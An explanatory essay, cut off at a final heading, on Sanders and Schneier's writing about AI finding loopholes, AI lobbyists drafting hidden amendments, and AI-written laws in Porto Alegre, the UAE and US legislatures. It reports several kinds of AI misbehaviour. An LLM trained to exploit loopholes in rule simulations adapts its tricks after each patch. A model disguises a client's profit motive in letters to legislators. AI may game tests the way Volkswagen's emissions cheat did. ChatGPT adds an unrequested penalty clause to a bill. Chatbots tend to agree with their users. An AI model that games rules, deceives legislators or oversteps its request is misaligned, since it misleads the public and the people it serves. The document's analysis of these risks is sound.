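# Nathan E. Sanders on AI-Written Laws and AI in Legislatures

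## 2021: Could an AI find loopholes in lawmaking?

Nathan E. Sanders is a data scientist who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect lawmaking. He has done most of this work with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. The work began with a technical paper in 2021, reached a general audience in 2023 with a warning about AI lobbyists, and led to a joint book, *Rewiring Democracy*, in 2025.

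Sanders holds a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics, has led data science teams at companies including WarnerMedia, and served as a science policy fellow in the Massachusetts Senate and House, according to his biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. As a fellow of the center in 2020–2021, he helped create MAPLE, a platform for public testimony on Massachusetts bills. In a February 2026 interview, WPSU's *How AI is changing democracy*, he said he wanted to make policymaking more participatory, so that vulnerable communities have more say in the laws that affect them. The 2021 paper considers policymaking from an attacker's perspective.

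### How a bill picks up amendments

A bill is a proposed law, and an amendment is a proposed change to its text. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual process. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, which normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair chooses which ones to take up. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups testify. The next step is a markup, a meeting where committee members propose amendments and vote on them. If a majority votes to approve the bill, it goes to the full chamber with the committee's recommended changes.

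Lobbyists, people whom clients pay to influence public decisions, cannot offer amendments themselves, so they work through members and staff. (The legal definition is narrower. It excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, according to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.) Parrott (2019) described this in *What Role Do Interest Groups Play in House Committees?*, after a fellowship with the minority staff of the House Natural Resources Committee. The staff's checklists included asking friendly groups for witnesses before a hearing and alerting those groups several days before a markup. Parrott took this as support for the theory that lobbying is mostly a subsidy to legislators who already agree, with groups lending expertise and sometimes writing amendments or whole bills.

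Parrott mainly saw witnesses, briefings and polling. Carlson (2025) provides better evidence on the legislative text itself in *Statutes and Special Interests*. She compared the testimony of 2,137 witnesses on 108 bills about Native American affairs with the amendments that members then proposed, and found some similar and some identical wording. Her cases include underrepresented groups who used the process well, so borrowed language is not in itself a sign of abuse.

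### What Schneier meant by a hack

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) examined a more specific kind of abuse, the hack, which he defined as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. A hacker follows the rules but defeats their purpose and harms someone else. The tax code, his main example, works like a program that calculates the tax owed from a year's finances, and like any long program it has bugs. An error in the 2017 US tax law, for example, taxed military death benefits as earned income, though nobody could profit from that bug. A loophole is a bug that people can profit from, such as the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which let companies shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to low-tax jurisdictions.

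Lobbyists also get loopholes written into bills on purpose, sometimes without the sponsor's knowledge. Schneier considered this a hack of the legislative process rather than of the tax code, because the code itself turns out as its covert author intended. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such small provisions microlegislation, a concept that became central to what Sanders and Schneier wrote in 2023.

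Schneier thought we would probably learn within a decade how many unknown loopholes an AI could find in the tax code, but he expected to wait "a long time" for AI to hack the legislative process. An AI needs rules in a form it can process, a goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. Tax law comes fairly close to providing these, while the legislative process depends on how people behave, individually and in groups. He also asked in passing whether an AI could "independently discover gerrymandering", the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party.

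### A legislature as a graph and as a sequence

Sanders and Schneier (2021) took up that passing question in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, which they posted in October 2021 and revised in 2023. They asked what it would take to build such an AI, if one was still a long way off. Their answer starts with featurization, their word for all the steps that turn a real process into numbers a machine-learning model can use. For example, a photograph becomes a grid of pixel values, and a molecule becomes a network of atoms and bonds. Nobody had settled on an equivalent for the passage of a bill, so they proposed two. They chose legislatures because much of the communication there is on the public record and because the process ends in yes-or-no votes by a known set of people.

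In the first representation, politics is a graph. People and institutions are the nodes, and relationships between them (a lobbying contact, a shared committee, a reporting line) are the edges. Two arrays hold the information:

- The node-feature matrix $X$ has $n$ rows, one for each node, and $m$ columns for attributes such as seniority, budget or type of actor.
- The adjacency tensor $A$ has size $n \times n \times p$. It is a stack of $p$ square tables, each recording one feature of the relationship between every pair of nodes, such as how often they talk.

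The whole graph can also have a label, such as whether the bill passed. A model trained on many labeled graphs could then estimate the outcome for a new one, and how that estimate would change if two people who do not talk to each other started talking. It could guess at undisclosed relationships, or at the position of a member who has not declared one. It might also show which features or recurring patterns best predict the votes.

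The second representation is a sequence. Each event $x_t$ records what happened at step $t$ and who took part, and each $y_t$ records the state of the outcome at that point. The model is a function that turns the history so far into a prediction:

$$\hat{y}_t = f(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Such a model could estimate how a bill's chances change if a lobbyist calls the sponsor before the first hearing. It could also generate the likely next event, $x_{t+1}$, so its user could simulate how other people would respond to a move before making it.

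A small committee makes this more concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and the arithmetic is much simpler than a real model's. Ames, Brook and Cole are the members, and Dunn is a lobbyist who wants an amendment. Ames supports it (+1), Brook opposes it (−1), and Cole has not said. With one edge feature, contacts per month, $A$ is a single table:

| | Ames | Brook | Cole | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
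| Ames | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Brook | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cole | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dunn | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A crude guess at Cole's position is the average position of Cole's contacts, weighted by how often they talk:

$$\frac{6(+1) + 2(-1)}{6 + 2} = +0.5$$

Cole leans toward yes and decides the vote because the other two members are split. A hacker would want to learn from the graph, for example, that the figure would rise to $(6 - 2 + 4)/12 \approx +0.67$ if Dunn (+1) started talking to Cole four times a month.

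The sequence also records the order of events. Each event is written as a vector with entries for Ames, Brook, Cole and Dunn, in that order, where 1 means the person takes part and 0 means they don't. Dunn meeting Ames is $x_1 = (1,0,0,1)$, Brook talking to Cole is $x_2 = (0,1,1,0)$, and Ames talking to Cole is $x_3 = (1,0,1,0)$. A model might put the amendment's chances at 0.45 after the first event, 0.35 after the second and 0.55 after the third. Swapping the last two conversations would leave the table of contacts unchanged. But if the last person to reach a wavering member tended to win in past committees, the final estimate might be only 0.40.

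### What the proposal lacked

The weights in that example are made up. A real model has to learn them from past cases with known outcomes. Sanders and Schneier trained no model and ran no experiment, so the paper is a conceptual proposal. They knew of no curated dataset for these tasks. They say robust performance typically requires hundreds of nodes to predict node attributes, thousands of edges to predict links, and thousands of whole graphs to predict a graph's outcome.

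They expected the data shortage to ease. Legislatures have kept written records for centuries, and a modeler could draw approximate edges from shared committee seats and fill in the rest from cosponsorships and transcripts. A model trained on one policy area or state might also transfer to another with less data. Their expectation seems right for votes and speeches but doubtful for lobbying. The quarterly reports that GAO audits list the chambers and agencies a lobbyist approached and the general issue area, such as transportation. The paper's diagram has an edge between one lobbyist and one senator, which is much more detailed than what those reports list.

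Sanders and Schneier suggest that a gerrymander is a recurring pattern in the network that assigns voters to districts, so a model that picks out predictive patterns might find it. But a model trained on past elections would be recognizing a tactic that people had already used. To invent one, it would need a way of trying different actions and measuring the results. The paper devotes one paragraph to such a method, reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt and shifts toward whatever scored well. A simulation of the political system could supply the scores.

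Sanders and Schneier thought that people assisted by AI were the more viable threat in the near term. For example, an operative might use language software to search a trove of leaked messages. The revised text also adds large language models (LLMs), AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarize and answer questions. Once a graph model had identified the persuadable legislators, an LLM could write a separate appeal to each of them.

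### Loophole-finding since then

Researchers have since built parts of what the paper imagined. *Resilience* (2026) describes a graph network trained to predict who will cosponsor a bill, with legislators, speeches and bills as its nodes. Its results suggest that active cosponsors mainly back the sponsor as a person, while passive ones back the bill's content. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses LLM agents to represent individual lawmakers, drawing on their speeches, documents and votes. The agents deliberate with one another, and the researchers compare the resulting statements with the parties' official statements on the same legislation. These projects represent or predict legislators' behavior, but they do not find ways to exploit it.

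Work on loopholes in the rules themselves has gone faster. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a prototype to help policymakers, and it exposed a tax loophole in a case study. Their main bottleneck was the one Schneier had named, translating legal rules into a form a computer can run. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, skipped the translation and gave LLMs the legal text. OpenAI's o1-preview produced what appears to be a new and workable tax strategy, but the leading models of early 2025 were otherwise mediocre at this. When the researchers altered 36 known strategies so they would not work, the three reasoning models they tested each still classified between 12 and 20 of them as viable.

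*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to answering Schneier. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules, on matters such as drug patents, bankruptcy and airline fares, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They turned each set into a simulation with a score and used reinforcement learning to train an LLM to score well, without telling it to look for loopholes. The LLM rediscovered 61 percent of the known loopholes.

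Without the training, the same model found 54 percent when it made as many attempts. Some of the loopholes may also have been remembered rather than discovered, since they are on the public record. But memory cannot explain all of the results, because the trained model also found 52 percent of the loopholes planted in 20 invented rule systems.

Five years were enough to show that Schneier's forecast about rules holds up well. The forecast about legislatures remains open, because in these simulations the rules don't change and nobody has to be persuaded.

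Schneier had also hoped that legislators, watchdogs or the press would use the same tools to find loopholes in a bill before it passed, and he believed that defense would win in the long run. Liu and colleagues likewise propose stress-testing draft legislation, with human experts checking the results, but their longer experiments give less reason to expect defense to win. When the system added a rule against a loophole, the model tended to keep the underlying trick and adapt it to the new wording, and the number of loopholes was still growing after 100 rounds.

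### The case for publishing, and a worry about the cure

Sanders and Schneier considered AI hacking "fundamentally negative for civilization", so they had to explain why they would publish a sketch of it. They appealed to responsible disclosure, the computer security practice of reporting a flaw to whoever controls the system, which in a democracy is the public. But a software company can often fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, whereas this paper reached the public and potential attackers at the same time, and no one can patch Congress like software. A better defense is probably that the paper gives an attacker little help, since they would still have to find the data and build the model.

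Sanders and Schneier were also wary of the remedies. Dividing power among more institutions limits the damage if one is captured, but it gives an attacker more targets. Openness helps the public notice tampering, unless the attacker can also sway public opinion. People who suspect a machine is behind new policies may resist change in general, adding friction to lawmaking. Sanders and Schneier grant that this friction may be a valid defense, but warn that it would also favor the status quo over progressive reform, whether or not a machine was involved. The US Senate already has such friction in the filibuster, which usually takes a three-fifths vote to overcome and which Schneier lists among the hacks.

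## 2023: The warning about AI lobbyists and hidden amendments

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On January 15, 2023, Sanders and Schneier took their argument to a general audience in a New York Times essay, *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*. They argued that AI lobbyists were a far greater threat than AI poets or sitcom writers.

Automated political messages were already a familiar problem. About five years earlier, the Federal Communications Commission had probably received at least a million machine-drafted comments on net neutrality, and in 2019 a Harvard undergraduate used a text generator to submit 1,001 comments on a Medicaid question as a test. Those efforts relied on volume, but Sanders and Schneier expected an AI lobbyist to target particular legislators. A model of political networks might identify a member of Congress who has influence with the leadership but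 gets little attention from other lobbyists, and a chatbot would then write a message tailored to that member. ChatGPT could already write such messages, so they thought only the targeting was missing.

The Times then printed a reply, written by ChatGPT, that argued against regulating the technology behind ChatGPT. Sanders and Schneier described the exchange in a February follow-up, the Belfer Center's *We Don't Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI*, and wrote that they were starting to get worried. But the letter is weak evidence for their argument. It showed that ChatGPT could write a publishable opinion, which few people doubted by then, and it involved no targeting.

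An experiment from the same month is more informative. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model a bill's summary and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1 percent of 485 cases, only about 20 more than if it had always answered "no" (70.9 percent). But its immediate predecessor had scored 52.2 percent, and Nay expected the improvement to continue.

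The model also wrote to the bills' sponsors. Writing for the drug company Alkermes, it first endorsed a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices, which a drug company's lobbyist would be unlikely to want. Nay then told it to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to justify them with broader reasons. The model disguised the company's interest in its next letter, which still praised the bill but asked negotiators to consider the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing.

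### Hidden beneficiaries and McKay's amendments

Sanders and Schneier turned from letters to legislative text in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, which MIT Technology Review published in March 2023. The essay opens with a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of data collected from school students online. The bill appealed to education advocates who cared about privacy. According to the essay, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms, but their role was harder to see than the bill's public text.

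McKay's microlegislation is usually smaller than that, a single provision that serves a narrow interest and often goes unnoticed. She studied the Senate Finance Committee's work on the Affordable Care Act in 2009, comparing the written preferences of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. She also traced campaign contributions and fundraising events, and used plagiarism-detection software to find lobbyists' requests in the senators' text. Her university summarizes the results in the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*:

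| Outcome for a lobbying group | Did not contribute | Contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its preferences met in the chair's draft | 22% | 41% |
| Share of its requests met in the committee report | 26% | 43% |
| Predicted probability of getting an amendment it wanted | 7% | 26% |

In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay similarly found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others who lobbied the committee to have their requests introduced as amendments.

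Sanders and Schneier reported that contributions increased the amendments' chances of passing. Much of McKay's evidence is about an earlier step, whether a senator offers the amendment at all. Her university notes that most of the innocuous-looking phrases in these amendments never made it into the bill. A lobbyist can therefore get a senator to offer an amendment and still not change the law.

The essay goes too far in taking McKay's work as proof that computer models can predict an amendment's likely fate. Going by the last row of the table alone, a forecaster should predict failure for every group, since even contributors fail about three times in four. Knowing who contributed changes the odds but not the best guess. A fuller model might do better, but it would need testing on amendments it had not seen, preferably from another committee or a later Congress, because McKay's figures come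 from one committee working on one bill.

A lobbyist also needs to know what a contribution would change, which is harder to learn than whether contributors tend to succeed. Groups may give to senators who already agree with them, as the theory of lobbying as a subsidy suggests. McKay compared contributors with groups that lobbied the same people at the same time without giving. This comparison helps isolate the effect of contributions, but contributors may still have made requests that were easier to grant.

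A reviewer of her book for the Independent Institute sees less to worry about in her findings. The reviewer argues that lobbyists on opposing sides give legislators information that helps them choose well, and that total spending on lobbying and campaign contributions is comparable to what Americans spend on advertising yogurt, toothpaste and dish detergent. Sanders and Schneier also accept lobbying as a normal way to balance interests. But opponents can't argue against a provision they haven't noticed, so the argument about opposing sides works poorly for microlegislation.

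### An automatic amendment writer

The March essay imagines a system with three parts. The first drafts small changes to a bill and estimates whether a reader would notice their effect. Sanders and Schneier would build it by fine-tuning an LLM, or training it further, on past amendments and the bills they belonged to. The US Government Publishing Office provides the federal data. Since LLMs are already used to summarize long documents, one could also stand in for the human reader. If its summary of the bill leaves out the change, a busy legislator would presumably miss it too.

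This stand-in has become more realistic since 2023. In a 2026 Transformer article, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue described how Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the Vermont House, uses LLMs to reduce long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. A lobbyist could test wordings on the same kind of tool until the summary looked harmless. Legislators could respond by also asking the tool who would profit from each clause.

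The second part of the system estimates what each change is worth to a client. Economists already model how different taxes and regulations would affect companies, and an amendment's estimated value could be used as a score to train the drafting model. Sanders and Schneier thought the main challenge would be extracting the financial terms from legal prose so that an economic model could use them.

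The third part would plan how to get the amendment adopted. It would use the graph from the 2021 paper to learn from past cases how messages and money change people's positions. It might estimate how likely a contribution of a given size is to flip a vote. Together, the parts would generate millions or even billions of amendments, keep the few most profitable and produce a plan for passing them.

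A system like this depends heavily on its filter. Suppose it drafts a million amendments and one in a thousand would really do what the client wants. A perfect filter would keep those 1,000. If the filter also let through a third of the failures, it would keep about 333,000 useless amendments as well, and a lawyer who picked one at random would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding a good one. (The million and the one in a thousand are invented for illustration.)

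The best of the three reasoning models that Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested had an error rate of a third when asked whether broken tax strategies were viable. All three models rejected every broken strategy when asked whether it was *correct* instead, but the researchers had reworked the test cases until that happened. The researchers also had the models grade complete strategies written by other LLMs. The models' grades agreed poorly with a tax expert's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

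The models did somewhat better at drafting than at grading. Given the client's situation, the goal and the relevant law, which the researchers had already identified, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7. The researchers needed at least nine hours of expert time to construct and verify each strategy in their dataset, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Sanders and Schneier had expected AI to generate and analyze microlegislation "instantaneously and cheaply". Checking it was still expensive in 2025, although generating it is cheap.

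Conventional software could improve the filter by doing the checking. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes using an LLM to translate part of the US tax code into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so that a program could reliably find contradictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled to find the inconsistency without an expert's guidance. The translation is a weak point, since *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* found that even larger language models did not do it well enough.

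These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. But even in the June 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues, a simulation did the scoring, and nobody has built a simulation that can score an arbitrary amendment to a real bill. The second part of the imagined system therefore still looks like the hardest to build.

### Who would gain

Sanders and Schneier did not expect AI to take over lobbying completely, because someone still has to walk the halls of the legislature and supply the money. They granted that cheap software might give people who cannot afford a lobbyist some of the same power. Nay hoped it would, while noting that campaign donations arguably matter more than any letter. Sanders and Schneier predicted that AI would mostly help those who already have money and access.

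They saw scale as the main advantage for these clients. Lobbying firms tend to work in one state because laws, procedures and political structures differ so much between states. If AI could handle the differences, one firm might try to place text in bills in every state legislature. Winning a state legislative seat costs tens of thousands of dollars on average rather than millions, so a single donor can have a lot of influence.

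AI companies' own lobbying fits the prediction that money and access will stay important. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Lobbyists and political experts attributed the increase to more policy fights and to the industry's effort to build a more permanent presence in Washington. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another spike in the third quarter. If a chatbot could replace a well-connected lobbyist, these companies should have been among the first to cut their lobbying costs. But they also had more at stake in Washington than before, so the figures do not show how much of a lobbyist's work AI could do.

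### Old remedies for a new lobbyist

The obvious defense would be to detect text that AI has written, but Sanders and Schneier had little faith in it. Detection tends to fall behind generation, and human lobbyists would rework whatever the system gave them, so the final amendment would look like any other. The Belfer Center essay adds that a dragnet for AI text would also catch constituents who use AI or machine translation to express their own views. (In its report on the March essay, The Washington Times (2023) nevertheless listed improved detection among the authors' proposals. The essay does imagine software that flags suspicious spending around an amendment, but warns that the damage might already be done.)

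Sanders and Schneier preferred reforms that would work against any lobbyist. They wanted legislatures to rely less on omnibus bills, which combine many subjects and run to thousands of pages. A federal budget bill has to pass, so hardly anyone can hold it up over one bad provision. They saw this as the problem, and did not think legislators need to read every page. They wanted narrower bills, and more time for public review and testimony between an amendment's introduction and the vote.

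McKay's study supports the case for extra time better than the case for narrower bills. Although the Affordable Care Act was mainly about health care, senators offered hundreds of amendments to it in one committee. But she found that contributions were more closely linked to outcomes at the obscure amendment stage than in public votes and floor debate, so more public attention at that stage might weaken the link.

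The proposal for more time is in tension with the February essay, which lists a longer legislative process among the responses that favor the status quo and do nothing to make powerful people less powerful. The two are compatible if the pause is short and gives outsiders a real chance to object. Near the end of a session, though, even a short pause can kill a bill, which would benefit a lobbyist who wants no new law.

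The second reform is disclosure. North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, probably after the legislature had made its decision, and nine states did not require lobbyists to report their pay. Many states also did not count public testimony as lobbying. Sanders and Schneier wanted lobbyists to publish, within a few days of a meeting, a short summary of what they had asked for and why it would serve the general interest. They did not expect companies to be completely honest, but others can check a statement that is on the record. In the Massachusetts case, a prompt disclosure would have told legislators what Microsoft's lobbyists had asked for, which they could not learn from the bill.

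The essay also calls for limits on the revolving door, through which former members of Congress and other officials become lobbyists and sell access to their old colleagues. AI might put some lobbyists out of work, but Sanders and Schneier did not expect it to replace these former officials. The February essay adds limits on campaign contributions and penalties for organizations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents. Its most important recommendation is to make it easier for people to take part in politics, for example through paid leave to testify and childcare at public meetings.

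They saw it as a strength that none of these ideas was new or specific to AI. That also means the ideas face the same opposition as before, from many of the legislators and lobbyists who benefit from the current rules.

### What lobbyists have done with AI

In March 2023 Sanders and Schneier had not seen any lobbying firm use such a system. Schneier told The Washington Times that he expected to see it first in tax and regulatory legislation, where a small change can bring a client a windfall.

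Three years later, McQue reported more ordinary uses. Lobbyists and state lawmakers use AI to transcribe legislative hearings posted on YouTube, which lets them follow hundreds of bills across committees and states. This is a modest version of the scale that Sanders and Schneier predicted. The company FiscalNote sells government agencies a platform that tracks bills, helps draft legislation and forecasts whether a bill will pass. These features are rough commercial versions of the first and third parts of the imagined system. Neither the transcription tools nor FiscalNote's platform searches for hidden ways to benefit a client.

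Policy staff had told Priestley they feared that lobbyists would use AI to draft amendments for a committee, and that the text might reach a bill without a thorough legal review. She knew of no specific example. In their March essay, Sanders and Schneier imagined a carefully chosen change that does exactly what its author wants. Priestley instead described people who think they have "a lawyer in their pocket" and get a draft in front of a committee chair without the legislature's own lawyers seeing it. Such an amendment could do harm that even the lobbyist didn't intend. Having those lawyers review every outside draft would be a simple protection, and it might also catch some deliberate tricks.

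Priestley knew of no case, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. If lobbyists rework the machine's drafts, as Sanders and Schneier expected, readers will not be able to tell from the text how it was written, so the prediction is hard to test. Evidence would probably have to come from a leaked document or a lobbyist's own account, or indirectly from a sudden rise in narrow amendments in many states at once.

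In February 2023, Schneier and Sanders called AI systems "just tools directed by people" and located the threat in malicious human actors. By late 2026, Schneier was putting more weight on harm that nobody intended. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, a CyberScoop essay based on an August speech, Schneier (2026) described a person feeding an AI the world's tax codes and asking for profitable loopholes. He thought it would be worse if an AI exploited a loophole by accident while doing something else, because we might never find out. This could happen because people never spell out everything they want, including the limits they take for granted.

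His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, a cheat that went undetected for years. An AI told to maximize performance and pass the tests might find the same trick without recognizing it as cheating. Similarly, a lobbyist could ask an AI for bill wording that lowers a client's costs and get a loophole that neither of them recognizes. The disclosure rules that Sanders and Schneier proposed in 2023 would not expose the loophole, because the lobbyist could honestly report what they had asked for without mentioning the loophole.

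## 2023–2026: From the Porto Alegre ordinance to routine use

The first law known to have been written by AI was enacted about seven months after *How AI Could Write Our Laws* was published, and it came from an elected official rather than a lobbyist. Ramiro Rosário was a councilman in Porto Alegre, a city of 1.3 million people in southern Brazil. In June 2023, he asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters.

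The Wall Street Journal described his prompt as one sentence. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023), an Associated Press report, put it at 49 words, and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* put it at 289 characters. All three may be describing the same prompt, since a 49-word sentence could run to roughly 289 characters.

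Within seconds ChatGPT returned a bill with eight articles and a justification. It also added a clause Rosário hadn't asked for: if the water authority failed to replace a stolen meter within 30 days, the owner would not have to pay the water bill. Rosário told reporters he liked the idea and kept it. This clause probably deserved more scrutiny than the rest of the bill, because it put a new penalty on the water authority. Rosário had asked the authority for help and, by his account, never got a reply.

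Rosário told the Associated Press that he presented the text unchanged. But Global Voices reported that the first draft was incomplete because ChatGPT had reached a length limit. Rosário didn't notice until the council's drafting section warned him, and he then went back to ChatGPT for the rest. So the bill had at least one human check before the vote.

The 36-member council approved the bill unanimously in October, and it took effect on November 23. On November 29 Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called this a "dangerous precedent". He knew of no law against it but worried that more complex AI-written laws might follow. By the next day he had read more and changed his mind. He told Jeantet and Savarese that this was going to be a trend, "unfortunately or fortunately". João Bosco Vaz, another councilor, wanted the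 law revoked.

### Would disclosure have changed the vote?

Sanders and Schneier have discussed the case in several later essays. The first, *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Lawfare, January 2025), is mainly about the complexity of statutes. They note that the councilors didn't know about ChatGPT's role, and add that if the councilors had known, "it's not clear it would have made a difference."

Rosário told the Associated Press that if he had revealed the bill's origin, it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". This was also his excuse for keeping the secret, and Sossmeier's quick change of mind suggests that the resistance might not have lasted. Still, Rosário knew his colleagues, and Vaz objected to the method rather than to anything in the bill. Sanders and Schneier give no evidence for their doubt. Disclosure would probably have at least delayed the bill.

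In May 2025 they returned to the case in *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay for Foreign Policy. They approved of a legislator using AI in this way, but wrote that Rosário should have disclosed its use before the vote. This is compatible with the Lawfare essay, because councilors can be entitled to know something even if it would not have changed their votes.

Their account of Rosário's motives is less convincing. According to the essay, he was simply looking for help with a policy problem, and ChatGPT "did well enough that the bill passed unanimously". But Rosário told the Associated Press that he also wanted to start a debate about AI, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he had deliberately picked a boring subject so that the bill would pass easily. The unanimous vote therefore shows that free replacement meters were uncontroversial, but it is little evidence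 of how well ChatGPT drafts. A contested bill with opponents reading every clause would have been a much better test.

Other legislators announced their use of ChatGPT from the start, and often used it for the sake of the announcement. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced what he called the first federal legislation written by AI, a resolution supporting Congress's focus on AI. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT for a bill to regulate systems like ChatGPT, and said it got his office 70 percent of the way. He supported colleagues using it to write bills "as long as it's clear", and wanted the output watermarked.

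The Porto Alegre council would have learned from a label that ChatGPT had written the bill, but not that it had added the 30-day clause without being asked, which seems more useful to know. The disclosure that Sanders and Schneier proposed for lobbyists in 2023 could be adapted to cover this. A sponsor would state what they had asked the AI for and which provisions it had added, which Rosário could have done in two sentences.

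### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The Foreign Policy essay responded to a much larger project, a plan by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to use AI to help write its laws. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan on April 14, 2025. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would connect the AI to the country's laws, courts and public administration, and the AI would regularly suggest updates. The sheikh said this would speed up legislation by up to 70 percent.

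Skeptics feared that the AI would make up facts or fail to understand fairness and justice. Sanders and Schneier called these dangers legitimate but not new. People also make mistakes when they write laws, and residents of undemocratic countries already live under arbitrary laws.

They were more skeptical about the promised speed. They argued that drafting is rarely the bottleneck in passing a law, because most of the time goes into amending, trading favors and reaching agreement. If drafting took one month of a hypothetical year-long process, an AI that drafted instantly would shorten the process by about 8 percent. Getting near 70 percent would require shortening the bargaining as well.

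Figures from the US House of Representatives support Sanders and Schneier's argument that bargaining takes longer than drafting. In the Congress of 2023–2024, House lawyers drafted 30,494 bills, while members introduced only 10,564, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. Most of those proposals evidently stalled for reasons other than a shortage of text. The argument is weaker for the UAE, a federation of monarchies where fewer people have to agree. Sanders and Schneier assert that it holds there too, but they have no figures for it.

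They did take seriously AI's ability to write rules for dozens or even thousands of special cases. A ruler could then dictate a precise preference for each case, and might hide some of those preferences in the text. This extends their earlier worry about microlegislation from lobbyists to governments. The rulers of the UAE don't need to slip a provision past a parliament as a lobbyist would, so the danger there is mostly that they would use the power they already have to control more of the details of people's lives.

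Sanders and Schneier were hopeful about the "interactive platforms" that the UAE promised, where the public could comment on legislation. They pointed to experiments with AI and public consultation in places such as Kentucky, Scotland and Taiwan, and wrote that Emirati residents should hold their government to its promise, but didn't explain how. They also noted that Emiratis don't directly elect their legislators and that the country has a poor record on political rights and civil liberties. People can use a platform like this to tell a government what they want and still have no way to make it act.

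### From official projects to everyday use

Ohio tried AI on a whole body of law before the UAE did. In 2020, it began using an AI tool to revise its administrative law. Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor and later a US senator, claims the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation. That figure measures how much text the state deleted, but whether the text was unnecessary is a political judgment. Husted has also promoted the method for federal deregulation.

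*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes an AI model that the French government built to help Parliament consider amendments. If the model helps legislators see what a change would do, it could be useful against the hidden amendments Schneier and Sanders warned about in 2023. But a parliament that relies on the government's model has to trust the government to have built it fairly.

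The same essay, published in December 2025, reports that 20 percent of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI by the end of 2024 and another 40 percent were considering it. The 20 percent figure was already out of date, since the share had risen to 44 percent in the 2025 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, as Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2025) noted in August. The true share may be higher, because the survey only counts people "willing to admit" their use, as a member of the conference's staff told McNally in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation. But the survey covers any use of AI in legislative work, so it can't show how many people use it to draft bills.

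South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the country, about 60 people, and Kent Roe, a part-time member of its House, runs first drafts of bills through xAI's chatbot Grok. He told The Economist (*Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking*, 2026) that he also asks for a "constitutional stress test" and sometimes repeats a prompt ten or a hundred times to find the right answer. Repetition can expose unreliable answers if they vary, but if the model makes the same mistake every time, Roe will only become more confident in it. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, finds that chatbots invent things most often when he asks about case law, which a constitutional test needs them to get right.

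Monique Priestley of Vermont, who has no paid staff, uses AI more carefully. While researching how other states protect the personal data they hold, she learned from an LLM about a California law. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about its involvement, then introduced a bill based on California's. She told McQue that she also uploads draft language for suggested revisions and has another person review the results. During committee hearings she uses AI to check what lobbyists say, and she told The Economist that she has caught some of them lying.

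Priestley's experience supports a preference that Schneier and Sanders expressed in their December 2025 essay. They would rather have a legislator turn principles into bill text with a trustworthy AI tool under the legislator's "exclusive control" than with help from lobbyists who answer to a corporate client. That control is hard to get, because commercial chatbots belong to companies that legislators are trying to regulate. Priestley worries that those companies could tilt the answers, though she was surprised to get evidence of AI's risks when she asked about them. She also worries about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, since a legislator who is building a case for a bill is usually looking for agreement.

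### Congress and its drafting lawyers

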